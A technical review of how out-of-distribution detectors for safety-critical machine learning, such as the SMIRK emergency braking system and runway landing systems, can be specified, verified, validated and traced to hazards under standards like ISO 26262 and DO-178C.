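# Engineering and assuring out-of-distribution detectors for safety-critical machine learning: requirements, verification and validation

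## What is an OoD detector, and why must it be assured itself?

An out-of-distribution (OoD) detector is a software component that determines, for each input to a machine-learned model (the main model), whether the rest of the system may use that model's output. Engineers add one because a neural network produces an output for every input in the right format, however little the input resembles its training data, and is often wrong with high confidence. An OoD detector is one kind of monitor, a check that runs alongside a model while the system operates. Detectors are typically used in road vehicles, aircraft and robots. Many are themselves neural networks, so the system's safety depends on a second learned component, and engineers must show that it works too.

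### A braking system in the snow

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an automatic emergency braking system for pedestrians, which they published as open-source software together with its safety argument. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. Its main model is a standard object-recognition network, trained on simulated images of rural roads in clear daylight to draw boxes around pedestrians. Borg and colleagues deliberately left heavy snowfall out of the training images because SMIRK is not required to work in snow, but snow could still fall while it is running.

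When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds, the main model checks the latest camera frame for a pedestrian. If it reports one, the same frame goes to the OoD detector, a second network that measures how far the frame departs from the training images. A few hand-written rules then screen out implausible detections, such as flying pedestrians. If the frame passes both checks, the car brakes with full force. If the detector rejects the frame, the car does not brake automatically and the fallback applies. The fallback is whatever a system does after discarding the main model's output. In SMIRK it is the human driver, who has been driving all along; other systems alert an operator or switch to a mode with reduced performance.

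If the main model mistakes a snowdrift for a pedestrian, a good detector prevents a needless emergency stop at up to 70 km/h. If the main model misses a real person in the snow, the detector doesn't run, because it runs only after the model has detected a pedestrian. SMIRK also has no display, so the driver does not learn that the system has discarded anything. The protection therefore depends on where the designers placed the detector as well as on how well it recognises snow. There is no evidence of how well it recognises snow, because Borg and colleagues instead tested it on spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids that crossed the road.

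### Three boundaries that do not coincide

"Input on which the main model should not be trusted" can mean at least three things. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which the engineers specify that the system must work. For SMIRK these include a single-lane rural road, clear daytime weather and at most one pedestrian. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data. The model scope is the set of inputs on which one particular model is correct. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, write it as

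$$D_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where f is the model, 𝒳 the space of inputs and Ω(x) the true answer. People choose the ODD, the data set fixes the distribution, and the scope changes whenever someone retrains the model. It would be a coincidence if they matched, and there are examples of each mismatch:

- An input can be in-distribution and outside the ODD. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked 12,212 training images of runways against the ODD of a landing system and found only 7,868 inside it. A picture taken from too steep an approach was perfectly ordinary training data for a situation in which the system had no business operating. They removed such images before training.
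- An input can be inside the ODD and out-of-distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a rare European traffic sign that hardly occurs in the training images of a car for the European market. (A Chinese sign would be outside the ODD as well.)
- An input can be in-distribution and outside the model scope. Guérin and colleagues show an unaltered photograph of a frog, from the test set that belongs to the training data, which the network misclassifies. The same network gets 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong.
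- An input can be out-of-distribution and inside the model scope. In the same study the network still labels a cat correctly after the researchers have brightened the picture so much that most other pictures defeat it.

Guérin and colleagues argue that the model scope is the boundary that matters, because a monitor exists to stop wrong outputs. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same target. To test how well the in-distribution boundary can substitute for the model scope, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OoD detector by rejecting exactly the test images they knew came from outside the distribution. They then counted the main model's errors on the remaining images. The perfect detector did best on images of unfamiliar classes, but even then it let through more than 7% of all errors in at least half of the 18 tests.

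That percentage depends heavily on the mix of images, because every unfamiliar image counts as an error that the detector catches. For example, the model might make 600 errors on 10,000 ordinary images. With 10,000 unfamiliar images added, the perfect detector misses 600 of 10,600 errors, or just under 6%. With only 100 added, as on a road where unfamiliar objects are rare, it misses 600 of 700, or about 86%.

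The case for the ODD is that engineers collect their safety evidence for it, so a correct output outside it is luck, which the safety argument doesn't cover. Dario and colleagues therefore ignore correct outputs outside the ODD, arguing that such inputs should never reach the model. They also point out that the model scope is theoretical, since computing it would require the true answer for every possible input. Both positions seem partly right. A detector that follows the ODD perfectly still accepts the frog, and one that follows the model scope perfectly would let a landing system continue in weather for which nobody has tested it.

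### Two kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the appearance of the inputs changes but the correct label for any given input does not. That is, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same, where x is the input and y is its label. Examples include snow, a blurred camera, and nightfall for a model trained on daytime images. Under semantic shift, a new class of object appears or an existing label acquires a new definition. A traffic sign that did not exist when the engineers collected their data is one example. Hodge and colleagues note that a vehicle may have to treat a blurred sign differently from a sign it has never encountered.

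The distinction affects whether rejecting an input can discard a correct answer. A model that knows only cats and dogs cannot be right about a frog, so rejecting the frog loses nothing. Under covariate shift, the model may well be right, and there is no natural point at which the shift begins. When Guérin and colleagues brightened their test images in steps, the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Someone has to decide at which step the images become out-of-distribution. A detector that rejected every image at the first step would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

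### From an input to a score to a decision

Nearly every detector computes a score that should be higher the stranger the input is, and rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Known detectors differ mostly in how they compute the score, and a large share of them fall into three families.

The simplest detection method uses the main model's output confidence. A classifier's last layer usually produces one number per class. The numbers are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the detector rejects the input if the largest is low. This check takes almost no computation, but the model's confidence can be high when the model is wrong.

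Distance in feature space uses the main model's internal numbers. For each class k the engineers take the vectors that a late layer computes for the training images and fit a Gaussian distribution to them, with mean μₖ and covariance matrix Σ. A new input with feature vector z then receives as its score the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$d(z) = \min_k \sqrt{(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_k)}$$

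The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions in which the training data vary little.

Reconstruction error needs a separate network, an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. After training on normal images, it rebuilds similar images well and others badly. The mean squared difference between the original and the copy can therefore serve as the score. SMIRK's detector uses this method, compressing the frame to 1,024 numbers and rejecting it if the error exceeds 0.004. Borg and colleagues chose that threshold so that the detector would reject about as many validation images as there were outliers in the validation set, so the threshold depends on how many outliers they had included.

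The terminology is unsettled. Dario and colleagues would reserve "OoD monitor" for methods that use only the input, because an odd value inside the main model may come from an odd input or from a fault in the model. By their definition, most published "OoD detectors" are out-of-model-scope monitors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" differently, for inputs that fail to activate the internal features on which the model's prediction relies. A claim about any of these detectors means little unless the reader knows which boundary the detector was designed to monitor.

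### Counting a detector's errors

An input is positive if the detector should reject it. In a made-up example, engineers try three thresholds on a test with 100 positive and 900 negative inputs.

| Threshold | Positives rejected | Positives accepted | Negatives rejected | Negatives accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 30 | 9 | 891 |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 45 | 855 |
| Low | 95 | 5 | 180 | 720 |

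The miss rate is the share of positives that the detector accepts, which is 10 of 100, or 10%, at the middle threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of negatives that it rejects, which is 45 of 900, or 5%, at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces one rate and raises the other. To compare two detectors fairly, researchers often fix the detection rate (100% minus the miss rate) and report the resulting false alarm rate. At a detection rate of 95%, this detector has a false alarm rate of 20%.

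AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive input scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Joining the three points above with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.95, even though the detector rejects one in five ordinary inputs at 95% detection. Hodge and colleagues accordingly rank a low number of misses above a high AUROC in safety-critical uses, and add that too many false alarms slow the system down and reduce operators' trust in it.

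Each of these numbers needs a definition of which inputs are positive. When Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors over 54 test scenarios, the results depended on whether "positive" meant out-of-distribution or misclassified. Some papers use the word in other ways, such as the SMIRK study, where a true positive is a pedestrian with a correct bounding box.

### A checker that needs checking

Safety engineers have long paired a complicated component, the doer, with a simpler one, the checker, which can block the doer's output. This helps if the checker is simple enough for people to inspect and test thoroughly, because most of the safety argument can then rest on it. According to Dario and colleagues, traditional monitors check safety properties that domain experts specify, and this works well where a system can measure the relevant quantities. SMIRK's rule about flying pedestrians is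 one such checker.

Camera images rarely allow such rules. Nobody can specify in pixels what a road in the ODD looks like, which is why the engineers used machine learning, and a safety assessor would learn nothing from a rule about the activation of a particular neuron. Engineers therefore let the checker learn from data as well. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* that a learned detector used as a checker needs even more engineering rigour. Such a checker has gaps in its training data, a threshold tuned on a sample, and no specification that a reviewer could read line by line. In SMIRK, the checker learned from the same images as the main model, which affects how independent the two are.

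SMIRK was tested on images not used in development, with pedestrians up to 80 m away. The main model alone produced 330 false detections, too many to meet the stated requirement, and missed 210 pedestrians. With the OoD detector added, false detections fell to 23 and the detector rejected all the geometric shapes, but missed pedestrians rose to 2,972.

Borg and colleagues break down the 2,762 additional misses by type of pedestrian, and 2,546 of them were images of a single figure, a male road worker. The ODD expressly includes road workers, and the main model alone had missed this figure in only 54 images. The training images contained no road worker, but they also lacked the other two test figures, a woman in business dress and a child. The detector rejected far fewer images of those two, so absence from the training data does not by itself explain the rejections.

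These are simulated images, and the additional misses amount to about 4% of the road worker's frames. The system still met all its numerical requirements and braked in all 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian. But a false alarm in SMIRK permanently cancels an emergency stop, because once the detector has rejected an object, the system treats that object as an anomaly in all later frames. The designers added the detector to prevent unnecessary braking, but it also contributed to the hazard of failing to brake for a person.

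### What assurance would consist of

Assuring such a component involves four concepts from safety engineering. A requirement is a testable statement of what the component must do. Verification checks that the component meets its requirements. Validation checks that the requirements and tests fit the component's real use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context.

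ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, divides the work similarly. Verification covers the hazardous scenarios that developers already know, and validation searches for those they do not. For SMIRK, running the detector on cubes and cones was verification, while checking whether those shapes fairly represent the objects that appear on a country road would be validation.

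SMIRK requires its recognition component to reject false positive input "that does not resemble the training data", but a tester cannot tell from this wording whether a road worker resembles it. Cheng and colleagues criticise the field's usual definition for the same vagueness, since it refers to inputs that differ "significantly" from the training data. In their view, researchers have improved detectors against performance metrics such as expected calibration error, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its actual rate of correct answers, but a good value on such a metric does not establish a safety claim. They see no rigorous approach to developing, verifying and validating detectors in line with the intended function and the ODD. Their short position paper contains no experiments, proposes four safety requirements as a start, and leaves most of the method open.

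Two years later the gap had not closed, according to Hodge and colleagues at the University of York. Their October 2025 review covers dozens of detection techniques, for every stage from data collection to operation, but they found only limited work on verifying them in safety-critical domains. They cite one paper for this and did not count studies, so it is more an informed impression than a measurement. They also report that very few papers give a detector's running time, and even fewer give its worst-case running time. Without the worst case, nobody can tell whether the detector will reject an input before the car has braked.

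## What should an OoD detector be required to detect?

A requirement is testable only if it determines whether the detector was right to accept or reject a given input. The usual requirement, that a detector must reject whatever differs significantly from the training data, does not determine this. Cheng and colleagues propose four safety requirements to replace it. These solve much of the problem, but a useless detector can satisfy all four, so they need an addition. Guérin and colleagues would stop defining the detector's target by the training distribution and instead require it to catch the main model's errors.

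### Why "differs significantly" cannot be tested

To judge whether a detector's decision is right, a tester needs a measure of how much an input differs from the training data and a limit on that difference. The phrase "differs significantly" specifies neither, and other wordings have the same problem. For example, *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023) contrasts inputs that are "similar in their distribution" to the training data with inputs that "differ strongly".

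The training distribution has no edge that could serve as the limit. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) assumes that images generally become less likely the further they are from typical ones. Guérin and colleagues add that even ordinary test images lie outside the convex hull of the training images, which is the set of their weighted averages. They conclude that only the training images themselves are unambiguously in-distribution.

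Researchers avoid this problem with a convention that counts the test images supplied with the training data as in-distribution and images from another data set as out-of-distribution. This gives every image a label, but the experiment then measures how well a detector distinguishes those two data sets. Guérin and colleagues discuss two attempts at a firmer definition. One benchmark includes only images that two people independently labelled as out-of-distribution, which leaves out the doubtful cases that a tester most needs to settle. The other attempt calls a set of images out-of-distribution if the main model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. This definition is unambiguous, but it doesn't classify individual frames, which a detector has to do.

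There are also mathematical limits on what a detector can learn from ordinary data alone. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that no algorithm trained only on samples of ordinary data can learn to separate ordinary from foreign data for every possible pair of distributions, even if the two never overlap. Any finite sample leaves infinitely many possibilities for where the ordinary data stop.

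The result changes if engineers know a distance τ that always separates ordinary from foreign inputs. A detector can then, in effect, accept everything within τ of a training sample. It never accepts a foreign input, and its false alarms become rarer as samples accumulate. A requirement to detect any image further than τ from every training image would be testable, but somebody would have to justify τ, and for snow there is probably no such distance. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) likewise proves that detection is impossible in some scenarios and gives conditions under which it becomes possible.

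Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most existing scores do not measure difference from the training data. A confidence score measures how uncertain the model is about which of its training labels applies. A feature distance measures whether an input's features are unusual, but training does not require the model to learn features that its task doesn't need. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

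They also tested confidence-type scores on 14 larger networks, with thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images. On average, those thresholds also accepted more than 60% of the foreign images. These results show that a low score is no evidence that an input resembles the training data. They don't predict a detector's miss rate on a road, because they come from research benchmarks with deliberately hard cases.

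### Four requirements as relations between sets

Cheng and colleagues start from the ODD and from the main model's certainty. Let O be the set of inputs inside the ODD, A the set that the detector accepts, and C the set on which the main model is certain. As before, f(x) is the model's output and Ω(x) the true answer. The number ε is the highest error rate that the system may have. In this notation the requirements are:

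1. A ⊆ O. The detector accepts only inputs inside the ODD. If the ODD excludes snow, it must reject every snowy frame.
2. If the main model is uncertain and the system reports "uncertain", that report counts as a correct output.
3. If the main model is certain, its error rate is below ε, that is, P(f(x) ≠ Ω(x) | x ∈ C) < ε.
4. A ⊆ C. The detector rejects every input on which the main model is uncertain.

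Cheng and colleagues suggest judging whether a prediction is "certain" by checking whether it stays the same under small random changes to the input, rather than by the model's confidence score.

Requirements 2 and 3 together bound the system's error rate. Every input lies either in C or outside it, so

$$P(\text{error}) = P(\text{error} \mid C)\,P(C) + P(\text{error} \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C).$$

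Outside C the system reports "uncertain", which is correct under requirement 2, so the second term is zero. Inside C, requirement 3 keeps the error rate below ε. The total is therefore below ε · P(C), which is at most ε.

This argument does not involve the OoD detector. A model can be uncertain about an input that closely resembles its training data, such as a distant figure who may or may not be a pedestrian, and a detector that checks only for resemblance would accept it. Requirement 4 is meant to rule this out. When it is met, every accepted input lies in C, so any wrong outputs on accepted inputs are among the errors that requirement 3 already limits.

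Requirements 1 and 4 do not specify how O and C relate, so engineers can check the two requirements separately, with different data. Cheng and colleagues point out that a detector can meet both without producing any measure of uncertainty, since it only has to draw its boundary in the right place.

There is a gap in the argument, however, if one reads it as a promise about accepted outputs. Suppose the main model is certain on 9,000 of 10,000 frames and wrong on 45 of these. That is an error rate of 0.5%, well within an ε of 1%. A strict detector accepts only 3,000 of the 9,000 frames, all of them inside the ODD. It satisfies requirements 1 and 4, but the 3,000 frames may happen to include all 45 errors, and then 1.5% of the accepted outputs are wrong. In general the four requirements guarantee only that

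$$P(\text{error} \mid A) < \varepsilon \cdot \frac{P(C)}{P(A)}.$$

Cheng and colleagues suggest that once the engineers have fixed the detector's threshold, it may suffice to show that the main model's error rate on the accepted inputs is below ε. This measures the left-hand side directly, so nobody has to work out where C ends.

Both routes depend on counting "uncertain" as correct. This is reasonable if the fallback is safe, as when an alert human pilot takes over in time. In SMIRK, however, rejecting a frame that contains a real pedestrian means the car does not brake. The argument limits only wrong outputs, so the harm from withholding a right one needs a separate requirement.

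### Why a low calibration error is no substitute

To compute expected calibration error, researchers sort n predictions into bins by stated confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin b they compare the average stated confidence with the share of correct predictions, and then average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

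A model can have a calibration error of zero and still be wrong on 30% of frames, if its confidence is 70% on every frame. A model that is right on 99.9% of frames may be adequate for the system even if its confidence is always 90%, which gives a calibration error of almost 10 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a low calibration error does not directly support a safety claim, and that trying to reduce the error can easily lead to unnecessary engineering.

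If a model is well calibrated at the top of the scale, a detector that accepts only outputs with at least 99% confidence should let through errors in at most 1% of the outputs it accepts. But this requires good calibration in that particular bin, and the average calibration error can hide a bad bin. If 2% of predictions fall into a bin where the model's confidence is 95% but its accuracy is 45%, the 50-point gap adds only one percentage point to the average. Counting the errors among accepted inputs is a simpler way to assess safety and requires the same labelled data.

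### A detector that rejects everything

A detector that rejects every input has an empty accepted set, which is a subset of both O and C, so it satisfies requirements 1 and 4. It also lets no wrong output through, and since "uncertain" counts as correct, the system as a whole is never wrong. Cheng and colleagues state no requirement that would rule out this detector.

The missing one is an availability requirement, under which the detector must accept at least a stated share of the inputs it ought to accept. For most systems those are the inputs inside the ODD on which the main model is correct, because the detector is supposed to reject wrong outputs and nobody has promised that the system will work outside the ODD. The requirement therefore limits the false alarm rate on those inputs to γ.

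Engineers cannot choose γ independently of the other requirements. Suppose the main model is uncertain on 8% of the inputs that it gets right inside the ODD. Requirement 4 forces the detector to reject all of these, so its false alarm rate cannot be lower than 8%. If the system can tolerate only 5%, engineers have to improve the main model or relax the demand for certainty. Without a written γ, they might discover this conflict only when drivers start switching the system off.

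### From containment to probability

A single snowy frame that the detector accepts is enough to refute A ⊆ O, but no finite number of tests can confirm it. A learned detector that works on camera images almost certainly violates this containment for some images. Cheng and colleagues accept that formal proof is difficult and propose hypothesis tests on sampled data. Samples support claims about how often the detector fails, so the requirement must also be stated in terms of how often it fails.

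To express containment as a frequency, the requirement should limit the share of frames outside the ODD that the detector accepts, which is its miss rate on ODD exits. The share of accepted frames that lie outside the ODD is a poor substitute because it can be low simply because such frames are rare. If only one frame in 1,000 is outside the ODD, a detector that accepts everything scores 0.1% on this measure, even though its miss rate is 100%.

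The miss rate depends on which frames the tester collected. If 90 of 100 frames outside the ODD show fog and 10 show snow, a detector that rejects all the fog and none of the snow has a miss rate of only 10%. The requirement should therefore name the conditions that count as leaving the ODD and set a maximum miss rate for each. Li and colleagues offer some evidence that a detector's performance on one kind of foreign input does not carry over to another. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "anything else" class of cups and skyscrapers. It then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

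The detector must also be able to recognise the condition from its inputs. Cheng and colleagues give the example of an ODD restricted to Munich. A detector that receives only camera images is unlikely to distinguish a street there from one in another German city. They recommend specifying the ODD through attributes that people can analyse, such as weather or pedestrian features.

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* gives a workable example for an aircraft that estimates its position over a runway from camera images. The designers expect the model to work for sideways offsets of up to 10 m and rotations of up to 15°, and to reject anything beyond those limits. No such ranges exist for lighting, the choice of runway or stray objects in the picture. If one of these is new, the model must either recover the position or reject the image. Testers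 can therefore use numerical limits for the conditions they can measure, and for the rest they check whether the model's answer was right.

### Requirements that a test can fail

With these changes, the proposal of Cheng and colleagues becomes four measurable limits on the detector.

| Requirement | Quantity to measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the ODD | Share of inputs accepted under condition s, for each named condition s outside the ODD | α for condition s |
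| Uncertain outputs | Share of inputs accepted among those inside the ODD on which the main model is uncertain | β |
| Accepted errors | Share of wrong outputs among accepted inputs inside the ODD | ε |
| Availability | Share of inputs rejected among those inside the ODD on which the main model is correct | γ |

In symbols, the limits on accepted errors and availability are

$$P\bigl(f(x) \neq \Omega(x) \mid x \in O \cap A\bigr) \le \varepsilon, \qquad P\bigl(x \notin A \mid x \in O,\ f(x) = \Omega(x)\bigr) \le \gamma.$$

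Each limit has to come from an analysis of how the system can harm people. Each also needs a defined population of inputs and a statistical confidence level, or the same detector could pass on one sample and fail on the next.

Suppose the main model is right on 9,800 of 10,000 frames inside the ODD. The detector rejects 490 of the correct outputs and accepts 40 of the 200 wrong ones. Its false alarm rate is 490 of 9,800, or 5%, and the error rate among accepted outputs is 40 of 9,350, or about 0.4%. On 500 additional frames with heavy snow, it accepts 10, or 2%. Engineers can compare these three rates with α, ε and γ. A detector that rejects everything would fail the availability requirement. One that accepts everything would fail the snow requirement and have a 2% error rate among accepted outputs inside the ODD.

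The limit on uncertain outputs is the easiest of the four to drop, because engineers who measure accepted errors directly no longer need it to bound the error rate. It may still be worth keeping as an early warning, since a correct output that changes under a slight disturbance was correct partly by luck.

Even the full table covers only inputs that reach the detector. If SMIRK's main model misses a pedestrian, none of the four rates includes that miss, so the main model's requirements have to limit such misses.

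### Main-model errors as the target

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers wanted to detect model errors and used the training distribution as a proxy, assuming that a model handles inputs like its training data correctly. This proxy would make sense if errors were hard to measure, but anyone with labelled test data can run the model and see where it is wrong. Of the limits above, their view requires only those on accepted errors and availability.

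The experiments used three standard collections of small images, two of everyday objects and animals and one of house numbers. Each was paired with nine sets of out-of-distribution images: three with unfamiliar classes, three with changed brightness, blur or coarser pixels, and three with adversarial attacks, which are tiny deliberate alterations meant to fool the network. Testing every pairing on two network designs gave 54 scenarios.

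The simulated perfect OoD detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most scenarios with unfamiliar classes, and it did worse on the altered images and the attacks. It also rejected many correct outputs on those inputs, which cannot happen with unfamiliar classes.

They compared six real monitors in pairs, using a statistical test for whether one is better than the other across all the scenarios. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the internal values that the training images produce and rejects an input whose values fall outside them. It clearly missed the fewest errors but did not stand out at catching out-of-distribution images. A team that chose its monitor from out-of-distribution results could therefore have passed it over.

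The target also affects how engineers should build a detector. If the detector is meant to catch the model's errors, they should not use training images that the model gets wrong as examples of normal input. When these images were left out, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught an average of 77% of errors, up from 75%. The share of its rejections that were justified stayed at about 68%, although a statistical test found a slight loss.

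Later work on failure detection (predicting whether a model's output is wrong) agrees with much of this. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods optimised for OoD detection did relatively poorly at detecting failures. *TrustLoRA* (2025) adopts a rule close to that of Guérin and colleagues. Under this rule, a detector should accept a correct output even if snow or camera noise has changed the input, but reject wrong outputs and all inputs from unfamiliar classes.

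Li and colleagues give a further reason not to require a detector to reject everything unusual. Engineers often want a model to cope with noisy images or a different camera, so they design networks in which such changes do not affect the output. This goal conflicts with using the same outputs to detect the changes. A popular way to improve detection is to train the model to be uncertain on a collection of foreign images. In their experiment, this improved the detection of most unfamiliar classes but lowered accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%.

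The experiments of Guérin and colleagues have limits as evidence for a safety-critical system. The researchers set most thresholds at the value that best balanced misses and false alarms on the labelled test data, which nobody can do in operation. None of the image datasets has an ODD, so the experiments could not show what happens when a system leaves its ODD.

The model scope is also less clear-cut than Dario and colleagues claim. They themselves ask whether a heavily brightened picture of a dog is still a dog. Without an answer, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong. For object detectors, "wrong" depends on how far the predicted box must overlap the true one. Dario and colleagues require an overlap of 70%, which gives the same model a smaller scope than the more common 50% would. Still, a project can write an overlap threshold into its requirements and apply it to every frame, which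 it cannot do with "significantly".

The two sides mostly disagree about unfamiliar inputs that the model gets right. Under the limits in the table, the detector must reject any input outside the ODD, even if the model gets it right, while inside the ODD only correctness counts. None of the requirements then refers to the training distribution. The best reason for keeping it somewhere is that an error rate holds only for the kind of inputs it was measured on. The 0.4% in the example above doesn't apply to a frame that resembles nothing in the tests, even if the model happens to get that frame right.

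### Dividing the work among three monitors

Dario and colleagues answer that engineers should not have to choose a single target. They assign each target to a separate monitor and judge all the monitors by how many of the main model's errors they stop and how many correct outputs they discard. Their paper shares three authors with that of Guérin and colleagues, so it refines the earlier position more than it challenges it from outside.

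For this purpose they redraw the boundaries so that the monitors' tasks do not overlap. They place the training distribution entirely inside the ODD, reasoning that engineers should collect training data to represent the ODD and can remove any that falls outside it. An out-of-distribution input is then inside the ODD but unlike the training data. The out-of-model-scope monitor is left to detect errors on familiar inputs, although it may catch other errors as well.

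| Monitor | What it reads | What engineers can claim if it works | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | Position, speed, weather and other measured conditions, sometimes the image | The system was operating under conditions for which they specified it | The model can be wrong under those conditions |
| OoD monitor | The input and data about it, but nothing from inside the model | The input resembled the data from which the model learned | The model can be wrong on familiar inputs, and "resembled" needs a definition |
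| Out-of-model-scope monitor | The model's internal values or its output | No more than a measured share of accepted outputs is wrong | The share may differ for inputs unlike those in the test |

This division solves the problem of the ODD restricted to Munich, because a satellite receiver can check the position, which a camera cannot do. ODD monitors mostly apply explicit rules to measured quantities, and Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify such rules. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) also requires the system's architecture to ensure separately that an input is inside the ODD and that it is in-distribution before it reaches the model. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, assign both checks to one detector.

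The division also helps engineers decide what to repair. Hodge and colleagues distinguish parts of the ODD that the training data cover poorly from gaps that arise in training itself. For example, a model may fail to learn a particular traffic sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. More images of rare signs would help with poor coverage, but engineers would need to train the model differently to fix a gap that arose in training.

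The OoD monitor is the weakest of the three as a basis for claims, because it is still meant to detect when inputs cross the boundary that nobody can define. In their runway system, Dario and colleagues compute four simple properties of each image, including brightness and saturation, and reject images whose values are extreme compared with the training images. This rule is easy to test, but an unfamiliar vehicle on the runway may not change the brightness, and they acknowledge that new kinds of content are harder to detect than changes in appearance.

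*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* proposes a claim that doesn't exactly fit any of the rows. Its monitor checks whether the main model has found enough internal features that correspond to the runway, rather than to haze or colour. The monitor uses 34 of 512 internal features and reaches an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial test set. If it works, engineers can claim that the model had information about the runway to work from, which makes a correct answer more plausible but doesn't quantify how likely it is. The paper connects this to draft guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, which treats a model's input, output and internal representation of the situation as separate things to monitor.

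A system is harder to keep available with several monitors in series than with one. If three monitors each independently reject 5% of the correct outputs inside the ODD, the system loses about 14% of them. In their runway experiment, Dario and colleagues found that the monitors caught partly different errors, but judged the resulting availability too low for a safety-critical system. The limit γ therefore has to apply to all the monitors together, and engineers have to divide it among them before choosing any thresholds.

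## How can a detector's requirements be traced to a hazard?

A limit such as "the detector may accept at most 5% of snowy frames" is testable, but the 5% still needs to be justified. Safety engineers start from a hazard, a situation in which the system can harm people. They decide how often the hazard may occur, divide that allowance among the components and record each step, so that a reviewer can trace the number back to the hazard. These recorded, justified links provide traceability. In conventional software, engineers can trace requirements down to individual functions in the code. A learned detector has no such functions, so they have to use data and test results for part of the trace.

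### Links from hazard to code

ISO 26262 is the road-vehicle standard for hazards caused by malfunctions. Engineers following it derive safety goals for the vehicle from a hazard analysis, technical safety requirements from those goals, and software safety requirements from the technical ones. The software requirements must address every software function whose failure could violate a technical safety requirement, according to the clause quoted in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018). The standard also requires traceability from requirements to design, as *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) notes.

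DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, has two levels of software requirements. High-level requirements state what the software must do. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains that developers must keep two-way links between the requirements at every level, the source code and the test data.

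Suppose that a car could swerve if its steering command changed too quickly. A high-level requirement limits the change to 5 degrees per second. A low-level requirement specifies how to compare each command with the previous one and cut off the excess. A programmer implements this in a short function, with the requirement's ID in a comment above it. A tester writes a test that sends a sudden command and labels the test with the same ID.

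According to *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018), a function with no link to a requirement may be unnecessary or may add behaviour that nobody asked for. If a requirement has no link to any code, someone has probably forgotten to implement it. An assessor can find both kinds of gap without understanding the whole program. A requirement's number in a code comment does not prove that the function is right, but engineers have to think about a justification before they can write the number.

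Some low-level requirements have no parent requirement because they come from a design decision. DO-178C calls these derived requirements. Developers must report them to the people assessing the system's safety, who can then check whether the decision has created a new hazard.

### Where the chain breaks

Training sets a neural network's weights automatically, and nobody can say which weights implement which requirement. Dmitriev and colleagues call this the traceability issue and conclude that a learned model cannot meet the traceability objectives of DO-178C.

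They get around this by treating the trained network itself as the low-level requirements, since it specifies exactly which multiplications and additions the code must perform. This works for software at Level D, the second lowest of the standard's five levels of criticality, because the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply at that level. However, the weights remain as untraceable as before. An OoD detector needed to prevent a wrong output from causing a serious accident would normally belong at a higher level.

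*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) extends the approach to Level C, where those objectives apply. It uses tests of the networks to show that they comply with the high-level requirements, but finds it impractical to identify derived requirements directly. This is a serious loss for a detector. For example, SMIRK's detector sometimes rejected road workers, which no requirement called for, and only test results could reveal this, not a missing link between code and requirements.

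Testers also lose a second safeguard, structural coverage analysis. DO-178C requires them to check that their tests exercise the structure of the code, because code that no requirement-based test reaches may contain unintended functions. But a neural network runs the same arithmetic on every input, so full coverage is almost no evidence that the tests were thorough. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which one randomly chosen input exercised all the code.

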